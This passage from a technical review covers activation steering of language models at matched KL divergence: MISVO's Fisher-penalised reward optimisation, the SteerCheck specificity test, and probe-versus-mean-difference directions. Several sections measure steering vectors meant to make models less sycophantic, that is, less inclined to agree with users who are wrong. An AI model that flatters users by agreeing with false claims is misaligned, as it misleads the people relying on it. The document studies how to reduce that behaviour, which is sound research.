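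There are too many possible answers to sum over, but sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the KL. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) sample answers from the changed model and add up the exact KL at each token. They compared this with adding up only the log-ratios of the sampled tokens, using a GPT-2 model tuned to write positive film reviews. Both methods averaged 6.76 nats, but using the exact token KLs reduced the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate from 0.16 to 0.11.

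The behavioural effects of repeated steering seem to build up with some methods but not others. In *COLD-Steer* (2026), steering every generated token often worked less well than steering the prompt alone, perhaps because small errors compounded. But when Vitenko steered about 36 paragraph breaks per answer, the steering effect didn't fade, and repetition fell as the answers went on.

### How MISVO searches for an answer

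A penalty subtracts KL from the objective instead of setting a limit on it. In an early example, *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto et al., 2019) used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 while steering text towards a topic or sentiment.

Entesari and colleagues apply the idea to whole answers in Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization (MISVO). For each prompt, MISVO learns a separate vector $u_t$ for every position in the answer and adds it just before the output layer. It seeks a high reward $R$, such as a score from another model, while charging for each vector:

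$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[R(y)] - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t^\top \bar F_t\,u_t .$$

$\bar F_t$ is the average Fisher matrix at position $t$, so by the quadratic law the charge approximates KL. Replacing $\bar F_t$ with the identity matrix would give an ordinary penalty on squared length. The search works as follows:

1. Set every vector to zero and sample $K$ answers.
2. Score each answer and subtract the average score of the others, which gives its advantage $A_i$.
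3. At each position, compute the reward gradient $g_t = \frac1K\sum_i A_i W^\top(e_{i,t} - p_{i,t})$. Here $p_{i,t}$ holds the current token probabilities, and $e_{i,t}$ has a 1 for the sampled token and 0 elsewhere. This pushes the vector towards words from better answers and away from words from worse ones.
4. Change the vector by $\eta(g_t - \lambda\bar F_tu_t)$, sample new answers and repeat.

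The experiments use $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$ and either 16 rounds of 16 answers or 32 rounds of 32. MISVO returns the best answer from any round. The vector at position 200 is the same for every sampled answer, even though the preceding sentences may be quite different.

MISVO estimates the Fisher matrices from the first round's answers, so it needs no extra sampling. The vectors are all zero in that round, so the answers come from the unsteered model. MISVO averages the matrices over these answers and keeps the averages fixed. It doesn't have to build the matrices, which would have 17 million entries at each position for a hidden state of 4,096 entries. Instead, it computes $v = Wu_t$ and then $F_tu_t = W^\top\big(p\odot v - p\,(p^\top v)\big)$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

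### What the Fisher penalty leaves out

Entesari and colleagues prove that the gradient of the whole-answer KL has two parts:

$$\nabla_{u_t}\mathrm{KL} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[F_t(u_t)\,u_t\big]}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\nabla_{u_t}\log q(y_t\mid y_{<t})\;\ell_{>t}\big]}_{\text{through later tokens}} .$$

$F_t(u_t)$ is the Fisher matrix at the steered prediction, and $\ell_{>t}$ is the log-ratio of steered to unsteered probability for the rest of the answer. In the two-token example, making "Sorry" more likely raises the KL of the first token, which is the direct part. It also increases the chance of reaching a second prediction whose KL is 0.49 nats higher, which is the part through later tokens.

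*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) distinguishes answer-level KL, which penalises each token for its own divergence and that of all later tokens, from token-level KL, which penalises each token only for its own. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that common training code leaves out the later tokens' divergence. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, including it reduced the KL faster.

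MISVO leaves it out deliberately, because estimates from a few samples are noisy. It also evaluates the Fisher matrix at zero steering and on unsteered text. A theorem bounds the total error:

$$\lVert\nabla_{u_t}\mathrm{KL} - \bar F_tu_t\rVert \le B^3\Big(3\lVert u_t\rVert^2 + \sqrt V\,\lVert u_t\rVert\sum_{s<t}\lVert u_s\rVert + \sum_{s>t}\lVert u_s\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $B$ is the most that $W$ can lengthen a vector. The three terms cover the change in the Fisher matrix as the push grows, the change in the preceding text, and the missing later part. Halving every vector halves the penalty's gradient but quarters the bound, so for small enough vectors the approximation is accurate.

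However, "small enough" means extremely small. With a vocabulary of 100,000, an answer of 512 tokens and vectors of equal length, the bound at the last position is larger than the penalty's own gradient unless $B\lVert u_t\rVert$, the most a vector could shift the logits, is below about 0.000003. The bound is a worst case, and the real error may be far lower, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for pushes strong enough to change an answer. It also covers only a single gradient and doesn't bound the errors that accumulate over many rounds.

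The penalty can be far off. In the earlier boiling-soup example, raising the logit of "salty" by 6 takes its probability from 1% to 80%. The reverse KL is 3.2 nats, but the Fisher formula gives 0.18 because it uses the unsteered distribution, where the model is nearly certain. For large enough pushes, the formula instead overestimates the reverse KL, because it grows with the square of the push while the reverse KL can't exceed $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats.

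### Rewards, text quality and cost

Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO on 500 open-ended prompts from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), using a small reward model as the scorer, and on 120 programming problems from MBPP+, where the reward is the share of unit tests passed. They compared it with best-of-n and with AISP, a method from Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*. AISP adds random vectors at the same place as MISVO and averages them, giving more weight to those whose answers scored well. All three methods sampled the same number of answers per prompt, and the table gives the average reward of the best one:

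| Task | Model | Best-of-n | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | LFM2.5-1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| SHP | Gemma3-4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| SHP | Llama-3-8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| SHP | Phi-4 (14B) | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| MBPP+ | LFM2.5-1.2B | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| MBPP+ | Gemma3-4B | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| MBPP+ | Llama-3-8B | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

For MBPP+, the AISP column shows the better of two settings. MISVO has the highest mean in six of the seven rows, tied with best-of-n in the last of the six. The MBPP+ gains are small relative to the variation between runs, with standard deviations of up to 2.7 points for MISVO over three seeds.

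Text quality, as measured by diversity and coherence, hardly changed. Diversity, which falls when an answer repeats phrases, was slightly higher than for best-of-n on SHP and equal or slightly lower on MBPP+. Coherence, the similarity between the embeddings of prompt and answer, was within 0.02 of best-of-n except for the smallest model on MBPP+, where it was higher. Neither metric measures whether an answer is correct. On SHP, the scorer is also the reward model that MISVO optimised against, so a higher score may partly reflect that model's quirks.

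MISVO took about twice as long per prompt as best-of-n, 49 seconds versus 24 on LFM2.5 and 167 versus 79 on Gemma. It also used about three times the memory. Best-of-n could have sampled roughly twice as many answers in the same time.

### Fisher penalty or length penalty?

On 100 SHP prompts with LFM2.5, Entesari and colleagues also swapped the Fisher penalty for others and measured KL. The last column below divides KL by squared length, which under the quadratic law depends only on the directions of the vectors:

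| Method | Reward | Length of all vectors combined | KL, in nats | KL per 10,000 units of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher penalty (MISVO) | 9.60 | 339.9 | 47.5 | 4.1 |
| Length penalty | 8.39 | 48.3 | 0.92 | 3.9 |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459.3 | 120.1 | 5.7 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 474.6 | 162.2 | 7.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,631.7 | 303.9 | 0.4 |
| Best of 256 | 8.89 | – | – | – |

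The Fisher penalty beat the length penalty by 1.21 points, but with more than 50 times the KL. The length penalty was so strict that it allowed almost no steering. A fair test would weaken the length penalty until its KL matched the Fisher penalty's 47.5 nats and then compare rewards, but Entesari and colleagues report no such tuning. Comparing two steering vectors at different strengths has the same problem.

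The last column suggests that the Fisher penalty found directions with 43% less KL per unit of squared length than unpenalised steering. It did no better than the length penalty on this measure. If the quadratic law held over the whole range, stretching the length-penalised vectors to 339.9 would give about 46 nats, almost the same as MISVO's 47.5. The law probably doesn't hold that far, and the stretched vectors might get less reward, but the table gives no reason to prefer the Fisher penalty to the length penalty for picking directions.

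The length penalty's reward is also lower than expected. It allows so little steering that the search amounts to drawing 256 answers from nearly the unsteered model, so it should score about as well as best-of-256. Chance or different sampling settings may explain the gap. Rewards vary so much between prompts that each average has a standard error of about 0.3, so even MISVO's lead over steering with no penalty could be noise.

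Penalising KL directly gave less reward and more KL than penalising the approximation. In a separate run on 500 prompts, reward fell as the penalty came closer to the true KL gradient. The fixed Fisher matrix gave a reward of 9.26, computing it on steered text gave 9.06, recomputing it at the steered predictions gave 8.92, and using KL itself gave 8.35. MISVO's success therefore probably doesn't come from approximating KL accurately. A fixed matrix may add less noise to each step.

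All these KL values come from text written by the unsteered model, so they aren't the KL of whole answers and may understate it, as in the two-token example. Even so, 47.5 nats is about ten times the most that best-of-256 can produce. Spread over 512 tokens, it is only 0.09 nats per token, just under the 0.1 that Siu and colleagues allow for the first token of an answer.

AISP doesn't settle the question of length versus KL either. The penalty that Kanai and colleagues call a KL divergence compares distributions over the added vectors, not over text, and equals the vectors' squared length times a constant. At the setting used here, the penalty's reference point also follows the vectors 99.9% of the way as they grow, so the penalty hardly restrains them. The resulting KL depends heavily on tuning. In Kanai and colleagues' tests with Llama-3-8B, changing one setting cut the KL of whole answers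 from 140.9 to 19.3 nats while the reward stayed almost the same.

*FishBack* (Wang and colleagues) makes a better-controlled comparison, but only for single predictions. It matches the change in a target concept, a grammatical form of a verb, and compares KL on everything else. Directions chosen with the Fisher matrix had lower off-target KL than individual steering baselines, by median factors of 1.4 to 6.5 in GPT-2 Small and 1.8 to 3.6 at early and middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models. Most of this advantage disappeared when ordinary length replaced the Fisher matrix, so it came mainly from the matrix. But the Fisher method minimises an approximation of the same KL used to score it, so its lead is evidence that the approximation works, not that lower KL means less damage.

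## Testing whether a steering effect is specific at equal KL: SteerCheck

Any strong enough steering vector disturbs the model, and that disturbance alone may raise a behaviour score, largely regardless of the vector's direction. Researchers usually check for this by testing random vectors of the same length. If the steering vector moves the score further, they often conclude that its effect is specific to the intended concept.

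That check can be too easy, because a random vector of equal length usually disturbs the model less. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pushed hidden states at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small along several kinds of direction and measured the KL. Random directions changed the predictions less than differences between two artificial hidden states, which had the same mean and covariance as real ones. Differences between two real hidden states had almost the same effect as the artificial differences. The extra KL therefore comes mostly from how hidden states vary in general, not from any particular concept. This may be why Shafran and Geva found that outputs were more sensitive along mean-difference vectors, which are also differences between hidden states, than along random ones.

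*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows that the choice of comparison vector can change the conclusion. In Qwen, a vector for a particular task had a normalized effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random vector of the same length. But three more structured vectors of that length had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. In Llama, the task vector had an effect of 0.824, and none of the four comparison vectors exceeded 0.085.

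Luo and colleagues propose a test, SteerCheck, that addresses both problems. It scales every vector to the same KL on neutral text and includes comparison vectors with more structure than random ones.

### Choosing the strength without seeing the behaviour

The main experiment uses a mean-difference vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, that is, less inclined to agree with users when they are wrong. Luo and colleagues add it at layer 28 to every token after the prompt. The behaviour score is the gap between the logits of two competing answers, and the effect is the average change in that gap over 128 questions. The procedure is:

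1. Fix the neutral prompts, the 16-token horizon and the KL budget.
2. For each vector, use only the neutral prompts to find one strength with too little KL and another with too much, then narrow the gap until the forward KL is between 0.09 and 0.11 nats.
3. Record a digital fingerprint of every direction, so that nobody can swap one later.
4. Measure the behaviour.

The match isn't exact. By the small-push law, the same vector would have about 11% more effect at 0.11 nats than at 0.09.

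### What equal KL leaves free

Under that law, a vector's effect at a budget of $\kappa$ nats is about $\sqrt{2\kappa}\,v^\top\nabla s/\sqrt{v^\top Fv}$. Suppose vector A raises the score by 4 per unit of strength and has $v^\top Fv = 4$, while vector B raises it by 2 and has $v^\top Fv = 0.25$. At equal length, A has twice the effect of B. At 0.1 nats, A has a strength of 0.22 and an effect of 0.89, while B has a strength of 0.89 and an effect of 1.79, twice that of A.

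If $F$ is invertible, the largest possible effect at a given budget is $\sqrt{2\kappa\,\nabla s^\top F^{-1}\nabla s}$, reached by steering along $F^{-1}\nabla s$. This is the direction in which the score increases fastest, adjusted to avoid directions that disturb neutral text. At equal KL, the effects of different vectors differ only because of how well each vector aligns with this best direction, as measured by the cosine under the Fisher matrix rather than the ordinary cosine. A vector can score well either by changing the behaviour a lot or by changing neutral text very little.

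### The 960 comparison vectors

Luo and colleagues drew 320 comparison vectors from each of three families:

- Isotropic vectors point in completely random directions.
- PCA vectors are random combinations of the eight directions along which the activations vary most.
- Sign-randomised vectors use the same pairs of examples as the steering vector, but a coin toss for each pair decides which example to subtract from the other before averaging.

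The steering vector raised the behaviour score by 4.23. The comparison vectors, at the same KL, gave these results:

| Family | 95th percentile of effect | Vectors that beat the steering vector | Standard deviation of cosine with the steering vector | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

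The isotropic vectors were nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, yet their average effect was 1.12, or 26.5% of the steering vector's. Under the small-push formula, reversing a vector flips the sign of its effect, so random vectors should average zero. Some of the shift must therefore come from disturbing the model in almost any direction. Random vectors probably have to be long to reach 0.1 nats, which would make the formula less accurate for them.

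The steering vector shows much less of this generic effect. It changed the score by 4.23, and reversing it changed the score by −3.90. Averaging the two changes gives the part that doesn't depend on the vector's sign, about 0.17.

Grouping all 960 vectors by their cosine with the steering vector shows how quickly the effect rises:

| Average cosine | Average effect | Share of the steering vector's effect |
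|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −0.70 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |

Vectors with a cosine of only 0.3 to the steering vector have 73% of its effect, and matching KL may be part of the reason. If the part of such a vector orthogonal to the steering vector had no effect on sycophancy and caused as little KL as a random direction (1/3.6 as much as the steering vector at equal length), the whole vector would have 30% of the steering vector's effect at equal length. Matching KL would require a larger strength, which would raise the effect to 51%. The orthogonal part may also affect sycophancy, since these vectors come from the PCA and sign-randomised families.

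Luo and colleagues also built vectors with a chosen cosine to $\nabla s$, the direction in which the score increases fastest. The steering vector's cosine with $\nabla s$ was only 0.15. The constructed vectors had an average effect of 1.70 at a cosine of 0.02 and 4.27 at 0.20, slightly more than the steering vector's effect. So the direction matters, but many other directions would have worked nearly as well.

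### Why sign-randomised vectors resemble the original

Giving each pair a random sign usually leaves some of the concept, because the signs rarely cancel exactly. Setting the KL afterwards then scales up whatever is left.

Suppose each pair's difference has length 1, with a component of 0.6 along the steering vector and 0.8 in some unrelated direction. With 100 pairs, the components along the steering vector typically add up to about 6 in one direction or the other, and the unrelated components add up to about 8. The total has length about 10, so its cosine with the steering vector is typically around 0.6 or −0.6. With 10,000 pairs, both sums are ten times larger, but the cosine is the same.

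In general, the standard deviation of the cosine is about

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(d_i^\top u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\lVert d_i\rVert)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, $u$ is the steering vector scaled to length one, and rms is the root-mean-square over pairs. The formula predicts 0.606 for the sycophancy vector, close to the measured 0.577. Luo and colleagues simulated the randomisation for 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, all using Qwen models, and found standard deviations from 0.44 to 0.92.

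All four sign-randomised vectors that beat the steering vector had cosine similarities between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they are mostly the same vector with some noise. Beating them is therefore a different test from beating vectors unrelated to sycophancy.

Consistent training pairs also make the test harder to pass. If every pair's difference pointed in the same direction, every sign-randomised vector would be either the steering vector or its reverse. About half would match the steering vector's effect, so no steering vector could pass, however specific its effect was. The test can still be statistically valid if, without a real effect, the two orders within each pair would be equally likely. But validity only limits false positives and doesn't guarantee that the test can detect a specific effect.

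*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) uses a different control, a vector built by the same recipe for a competing target. Comparing the two vectors' scores cancels any effect of the recipe itself that is equal for both, which a comparison with a random vector can't do. For sycophancy, a useful competing target might be disagreeing with users whether or not they are right.

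### The verdict and the positive controls

To pass SteerCheck, a vector has to beat all three families on both its mean effect and its seventh-lowest effect among the 128 questions. The seventh-lowest effect is included to detect whether steering works badly on some questions. Both differences must be significant at the 0.01 level after correcting for the three comparisons.

The sycophancy vector failed. Its mean effect passed against the isotropic and PCA vectors but not against the sign-randomised ones, where the p-value was $(4+1)/(320+1) = 0.0156$. It would have passed, with a p-value of 0.0093, if two sign-randomised vectors had beaten it instead of four. Its effect was less than 3% above the sign-randomised family's 95th percentile, while the KL tolerance allows differences of about 11%, so matching KL more tightly could change this part of the result.

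It wouldn't change the overall verdict, because the seventh-lowest effect failed against all three families. That effect was −1.50, so the vector moved the score in the wrong direction by 1.50 or more on at least seven questions. About 97% of isotropic vectors did at least as well on this measure. Luo and colleagues didn't establish how large an effect this part of the test can detect, so they treat the result as a failure to show specificity, not as evidence that the effect isn't specific.

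SteerCheck also ran positive controls to check that a vector could pass at all. A vector for continuing English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for reducing toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. These tests used 512 items and 999 comparison vectors per family.

The controls are weaker evidence than they appear, because they use a different kind of sign-randomised vector from the test that the sycophancy vector failed. In every block of 16 pairs, exactly eight differences keep their sign and eight are flipped. This cancels any component that all the differences share equally, so these vectors probably resemble the steering vector less. The positive controls show that a vector can pass this version of the test, but the version that the sycophancy vector failed may be harder. None of the three passes was robust to small departures from the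 assumption that both signs are equally likely.

### New questions and human ratings

Luo and colleagues next tested the approach on 1,024 factual claims from the FEVER dataset, and no model passed the complete specificity test. In Qwen, steering raised the score by 0.37 and reversing the vector lowered it by 0.90, but the number of correct answers didn't measurably improve. DeepSeek showed no reliable gain on either measure. In Gemma-3-27B, the score moved by 0.13 in the wrong direction.

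A further test put each of 64 facts in two prompts, one in which the user asserts something false and one in which the user asserts something true. A vector that makes a model more truthful should help it correct the first user without making it contradict the second. Luo and colleagues tested Qwen and DeepSeek with two scoring methods each. In all four cases, steering raised the score on prompts where the user was wrong, but in three it lowered the score on prompts where the user was right by more than the allowed margin. In those three cases, the vector may only have made the model more inclined to disagree.

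In the fourth case, Qwen with one of the scoring methods, the model's preference for correct answers grew on average after steering. However, it chose the correct answer for 50 of the 64 wrong users, compared with 51 before steering.

Three people then rated the models' written answers. Steered DeepSeek gave the correct fact to 11 more of the 64 users who were wrong and 2 more of those who were right, which met the criteria. Steered Qwen gave it to only 1 more user who was wrong, which didn't meet them. DeepSeek did better in these ratings, although Qwen had done better on the logit scores. Equal KL makes a comparison on a chosen score fairer, but doesn't ensure that the score represents the behaviour.

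The human criteria compare steered answers with unsteered ones, not with answers from the comparison vectors. Luo and colleagues planned to use an automatic judge for that larger comparison, but it agreed too poorly with the human raters. Other vectors with the same KL might therefore produce the same improvement in DeepSeek. The answers were also limited to 64 tokens, and nearly all reached the limit.

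### How much difference equal KL made

Luo and colleagues don't rerun their test at equal vector length, so SteerCheck alone can't show how much matching KL changed the result. Several of its findings don't depend on matching KL. The resemblance between the sign-randomised vectors and the steering vector follows from the stored hidden states, whatever the vectors' strength. The evidence that some vectors just make the model disagree comes from changing whether the user is right.

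Raj does compare the two rules, using 109 combinations of model, behaviour, direction and strength. For each, Raj tried 20 random vectors of equal length, 20 random vectors with equal KL, and 20 sign-randomised vectors of equal length. The KL calibration used the next-token predictions on 48 prompts about the other behaviours and allowed a difference of 10%. The table shows how often the steering vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of each group:

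| Model | Settings tested | Random, equal length | Random, equal KL | Sign-randomised, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23 | 22 | 21 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 29 | 27 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 30 | 24 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| All | 109 | 105 | 92 | 79 |

Comparing vectors at equal KL instead of equal length reduced the number of clear wins over random vectors from 105 to 92. Most steering vectors still won, so their advantage didn't come only from disturbing the model more. The exact counts are uncertain because each group had only 20 vectors and 18% of the attempts to match KL in Mistral failed.

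Randomising signs made a larger difference than matching KL, even though Raj matched the sign-randomised vectors only by length. This suggests that much of the difficulty of SteerCheck's sign-randomised comparison comes from how it builds the vectors.

On average, Raj's random vectors had almost no effect, even at equal KL, whereas the isotropic vectors in SteerCheck had 26.5% of the steering vector's effect. Raj's scoring may explain part of the difference. Raj steered each behaviour both up and down and counted movement in the intended direction as a gain. A disturbance that always raised the score would count as a gain when steering up and a loss when steering down, so it would mostly cancel in the average.

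### An operating point, not a dose

The KL match holds only for one model, one set of neutral prompts and one horizon, so two vectors with equal KL under those conditions may differ in KL on the sycophancy questions or later in a long answer.

Luo and colleagues also describe matched KL as an operating point, not a dose. If it were a dose, the effect at one budget would predict the effect at another, and by the formula, four times the KL should double the effect. In 12 fits, KL did grow with the square of the strength, but the change in behaviour per square root of KL wasn't constant. A vector that does better than another at 0.1 nats could therefore do worse at a smaller or larger budget, and the only way to find out is to repeat the comparison there.

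In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5, SteerCheck used directions learned by training and increased the size of the push more than fivefold. The score shift grew from about 4 to 12, but the model's answers rarely changed. Only one run reached the required 10% rate of changed answers, and its KL was 64.66 nats.

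## Comparing directions and methods across layers and models at equal KL

SteerCheck tests a single steering vector against controls. Two studies from November 2026 also use equal KL, but to rank different ways of steering. Sadeghi and Becker compare directions within three models and give each combination of model, layer and concept its own KL budget. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, compare eight methods in eight smaller models and use the same three budgets throughout.

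### From a probe to a mean difference

A probe is a direction $w$ for detecting a concept in the hidden state $h$. The score $w^\top h$ should be higher when the concept is present. Researchers often reuse a probe as a steering vector, and Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the best probe is also the best direction to add.

There is a reason to doubt it. Suppose true and false statements differ along two directions, but hidden states also vary widely along the first one for unrelated reasons, such as topic. A probe separates the statements best if it mostly ignores the first direction, even if the model relies on it. The mean difference $\Delta\mu$ keeps both. To move gradually from one to the other, Sadeghi and Becker use the family

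$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu ,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of hidden states within each group and every $w_\lambda$ has length one. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction suited to probing, and a very large one gives the mean difference. Their unit for $\lambda$ is $\tau$, the average within-group variance per entry of the hidden state. They tested 13 values from $0.001\tau$ to $1{,}000\tau$, plus the mean difference itself.

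The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, each steered about 44% of the way through its layers. For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the gap between the log-probabilities of the true answer and the most likely false answer on TruthfulQA questions. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds of positive versus negative words after the start of a Yelp review followed by "Overall, the experience was".

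### Interpolating in √KL

Sadeghi and Becker tested each direction at relative norms from 0.02 to 0.8, or a tenth of these for Gemma, and measured KL on 200 Wikipedia sentences from the WikiText-2 dataset. The tested strengths rarely hit the budget $\kappa_0$ exactly, so they took the two on either side of it, with KLs $K_1$ and $K_2$ and effects $S_1$ and $S_2$, and estimated the effect at the budget as

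$$S(\kappa_0) = S_1 + (S_2 - S_1)\,\frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0} - \sqrt{K_1}}{\sqrt{K_2} - \sqrt{K_1}} .$$

Suppose a direction has an effect of 0.30 at 0.001 nats, and doubling the strength gives an effect of 0.60 at 0.004 nats. For a budget of 0.002 nats, the formula gives 0.424. This is exact if KL grows with the square of the strength and the effect grows in proportion to the strength. Interpolating in KL would give 0.40, and interpolating in the logarithm of KL would give 0.45.

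These errors would be larger over a wider gap, but in the main experiments the budget always fell between the third and fourth strengths, which differ by a factor of two. In a separate experiment on getting models to say "I don't know", switching to the logarithm of KL changed no result by more than one percentage point.

The choice of divergence also matters little at budgets this small. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) matches random vectors to its interventions by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. For a small push, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about a quarter of the KL, so matching one also matches the other.

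### The best probe was not the best steering direction

Probing worked best near $\lambda = \tau$ in all three models. There, a random text with the concept scored higher than a random text without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. Steering worked best between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. The table shows each direction's effect at equal KL, as a percentage of the mean difference's effect:

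| Concept | Model | $\tau$ | $10\tau$ | $100\tau$ | $\tau$, same texts for probing and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 21% | 74% | 100% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 80% | 112% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 107% | 103% | 130% |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 76% | 121% | 129% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 142% | 151% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 127% | 116% | 54% |

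For truthfulness, the best probe's effect was 21–64% of the mean difference's. For sentiment, the best probe (at $3\tau$ in LLaMA and Qwen) steered about as well as the mean difference, but directions between the two steered better. When Sadeghi and Becker used half of the held-out reviews to choose a direction, its effect on the other half was 27–56% larger than the mean difference's.

These percentages depend on the texts used for probing and steering. In the main experiment, the sentiment probe read up to 120 words of a review, while steering started after 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering text for both, the direction at $\tau$ became much worse for steering sentiment, and the advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma. For truthfulness in Gemma, the direction at $\tau$ went from losing to the mean difference to beating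 it, mostly because the mean difference's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when they removed an instruction from the prompt. In all six cases, the best directions for steering were still closer to the mean difference than the best directions for probing were.

Matching KL instead of length narrowed the gap between the mean difference and the direction near the best probe, but largely left the conclusion unchanged. The latter needed 1.3–1.5 times the strength of the mean difference to reach the KL budget, so by the quadratic law it causes 44–59% as much KL at equal length. At equal length, its effect on truthfulness in LLaMA would have been about 15% of the mean difference's, compared with 21% at equal KL.

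Equal KL also allows a fairer comparison with random directions. In the "I don't know" experiment, steering along the mean difference made the models abstain more often on questions where their wrong answers were inconsistent. Abstention rose by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Steering along a random direction at the same KL raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, respectively.

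The effect per $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ wasn't constant in SteerCheck, so a ranking at one budget might not hold at another. Sadeghi and Becker checked this by rereading their saved curves at a quarter, half, twice and four times the budget, which is roughly half to twice the strength. The best steering direction stayed at $3\tau$ or beyond in all six cases. The direction at $\tau$ had 13–27% of the mean difference's effect on truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen and 61–72% in Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker report no confidence intervals for this check, but the result probably doesn't depend on the exact budget, since it held across a sixteenfold range.

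### Why Gemma needed a tenth of the relative norm

With the mean difference at a relative norm of 0.1, or 0.01 in Gemma, Sadeghi and Becker arrived at these budgets, in nats:

| Model | Length of hidden state | Length of added vector | Truthfulness | Sentiment | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | about 10 | about 1 | 0.0013 | 0.0016 | 0.0012 |
| Qwen | about 40 | about 4 | 0.0020 | 0.0024 | 0.0018 |
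| Gemma | about 40,000 | about 400 | 0.0020 | 0.0028 | 0.0018 |

Steering vectors of a fixed length would not work across these models, since a vector of length 1 would have almost no effect in Gemma. Hidden states often differ greatly in length between models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found that hidden states in GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times longer than those at matching layers of a Llama model.

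Measuring steering strength by relative norm removes most, but not all, of the difference between models. In Gemma, a relative norm of 0.1 causes roughly 0.2–0.3 nats of KL, about 100 times as much as 0.01 does. This exceeds the 0.1-nat cut-off that Siu and colleagues use, although the same relative norm barely affects LLaMA's predictions.

Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to Gemma's longer hidden states. But relative norm already divides by length, so length alone can't explain it. The reason may be that most of a Gemma hidden state is the same for every text. The variance $\tau$ is about 0.01 in LLaMA and 4,000–7,000 in Gemma. LLaMA's hidden state has 4,096 entries and Gemma's has 3,840, so a typical hidden state is about 6.4 from its group's average in LLaMA and 3,900–5,200 in Gemma. That distance is 64% of the hidden state's length in LLaMA and 10–13% in Gemma.

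A relative norm of 0.1 therefore moves LLaMA's hidden state by about a sixth of its normal variation, and Gemma's by nearly all of it. Squaring the ratio of these two shifts gives roughly 25 to 40 times as much KL in Gemma, which would account for much of the hundredfold difference. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains how this can happen. Each layer normalizes its input, so one entry of the hidden state can grow very large without much changing the next layer's computation. Such an entry adds to the length used to set the steering strength but carries little information about the text.

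The remaining differences between the budgets affect comparisons of effect size between models. For truthfulness, the mean difference had an effect of 0.33 in LLaMA, 0.60 in Qwen and 0.56 in Gemma. LLaMA had a smaller budget, although Sadeghi and Becker describe the effects in Qwen and Gemma as about twice LLaMA's at the same side effect. Under the quadratic law, LLaMA's effect at 0.0020 nats would be about 0.41, which would reduce Qwen's lead from 80% to 45%. For sentiment, LLaMA had the largest effect at the smallest budget, so equalizing KL would increase its lead over Gemma from 16% to about 53%.

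One of their experiments avoids this problem by comparing two vectors in the same model, so a nat doesn't have to mean the same thing in two models. They fitted a linear map between the hidden states of two models and used it to carry one model's mean difference into the other. At equal KL, the transferred vector had 44–93% of the effect of the second model's own mean difference.

### Equal KL within layers, unequal KL between them

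Sadeghi and Becker repeated the main comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference didn't make the model more truthful. They counted every tested direction within one standard error of the top result as one of the best. The sets of best steering directions and best probes overlapped in four of the 59 cases. The 60 cases are not independent, since neighbouring layers have similar hidden states.

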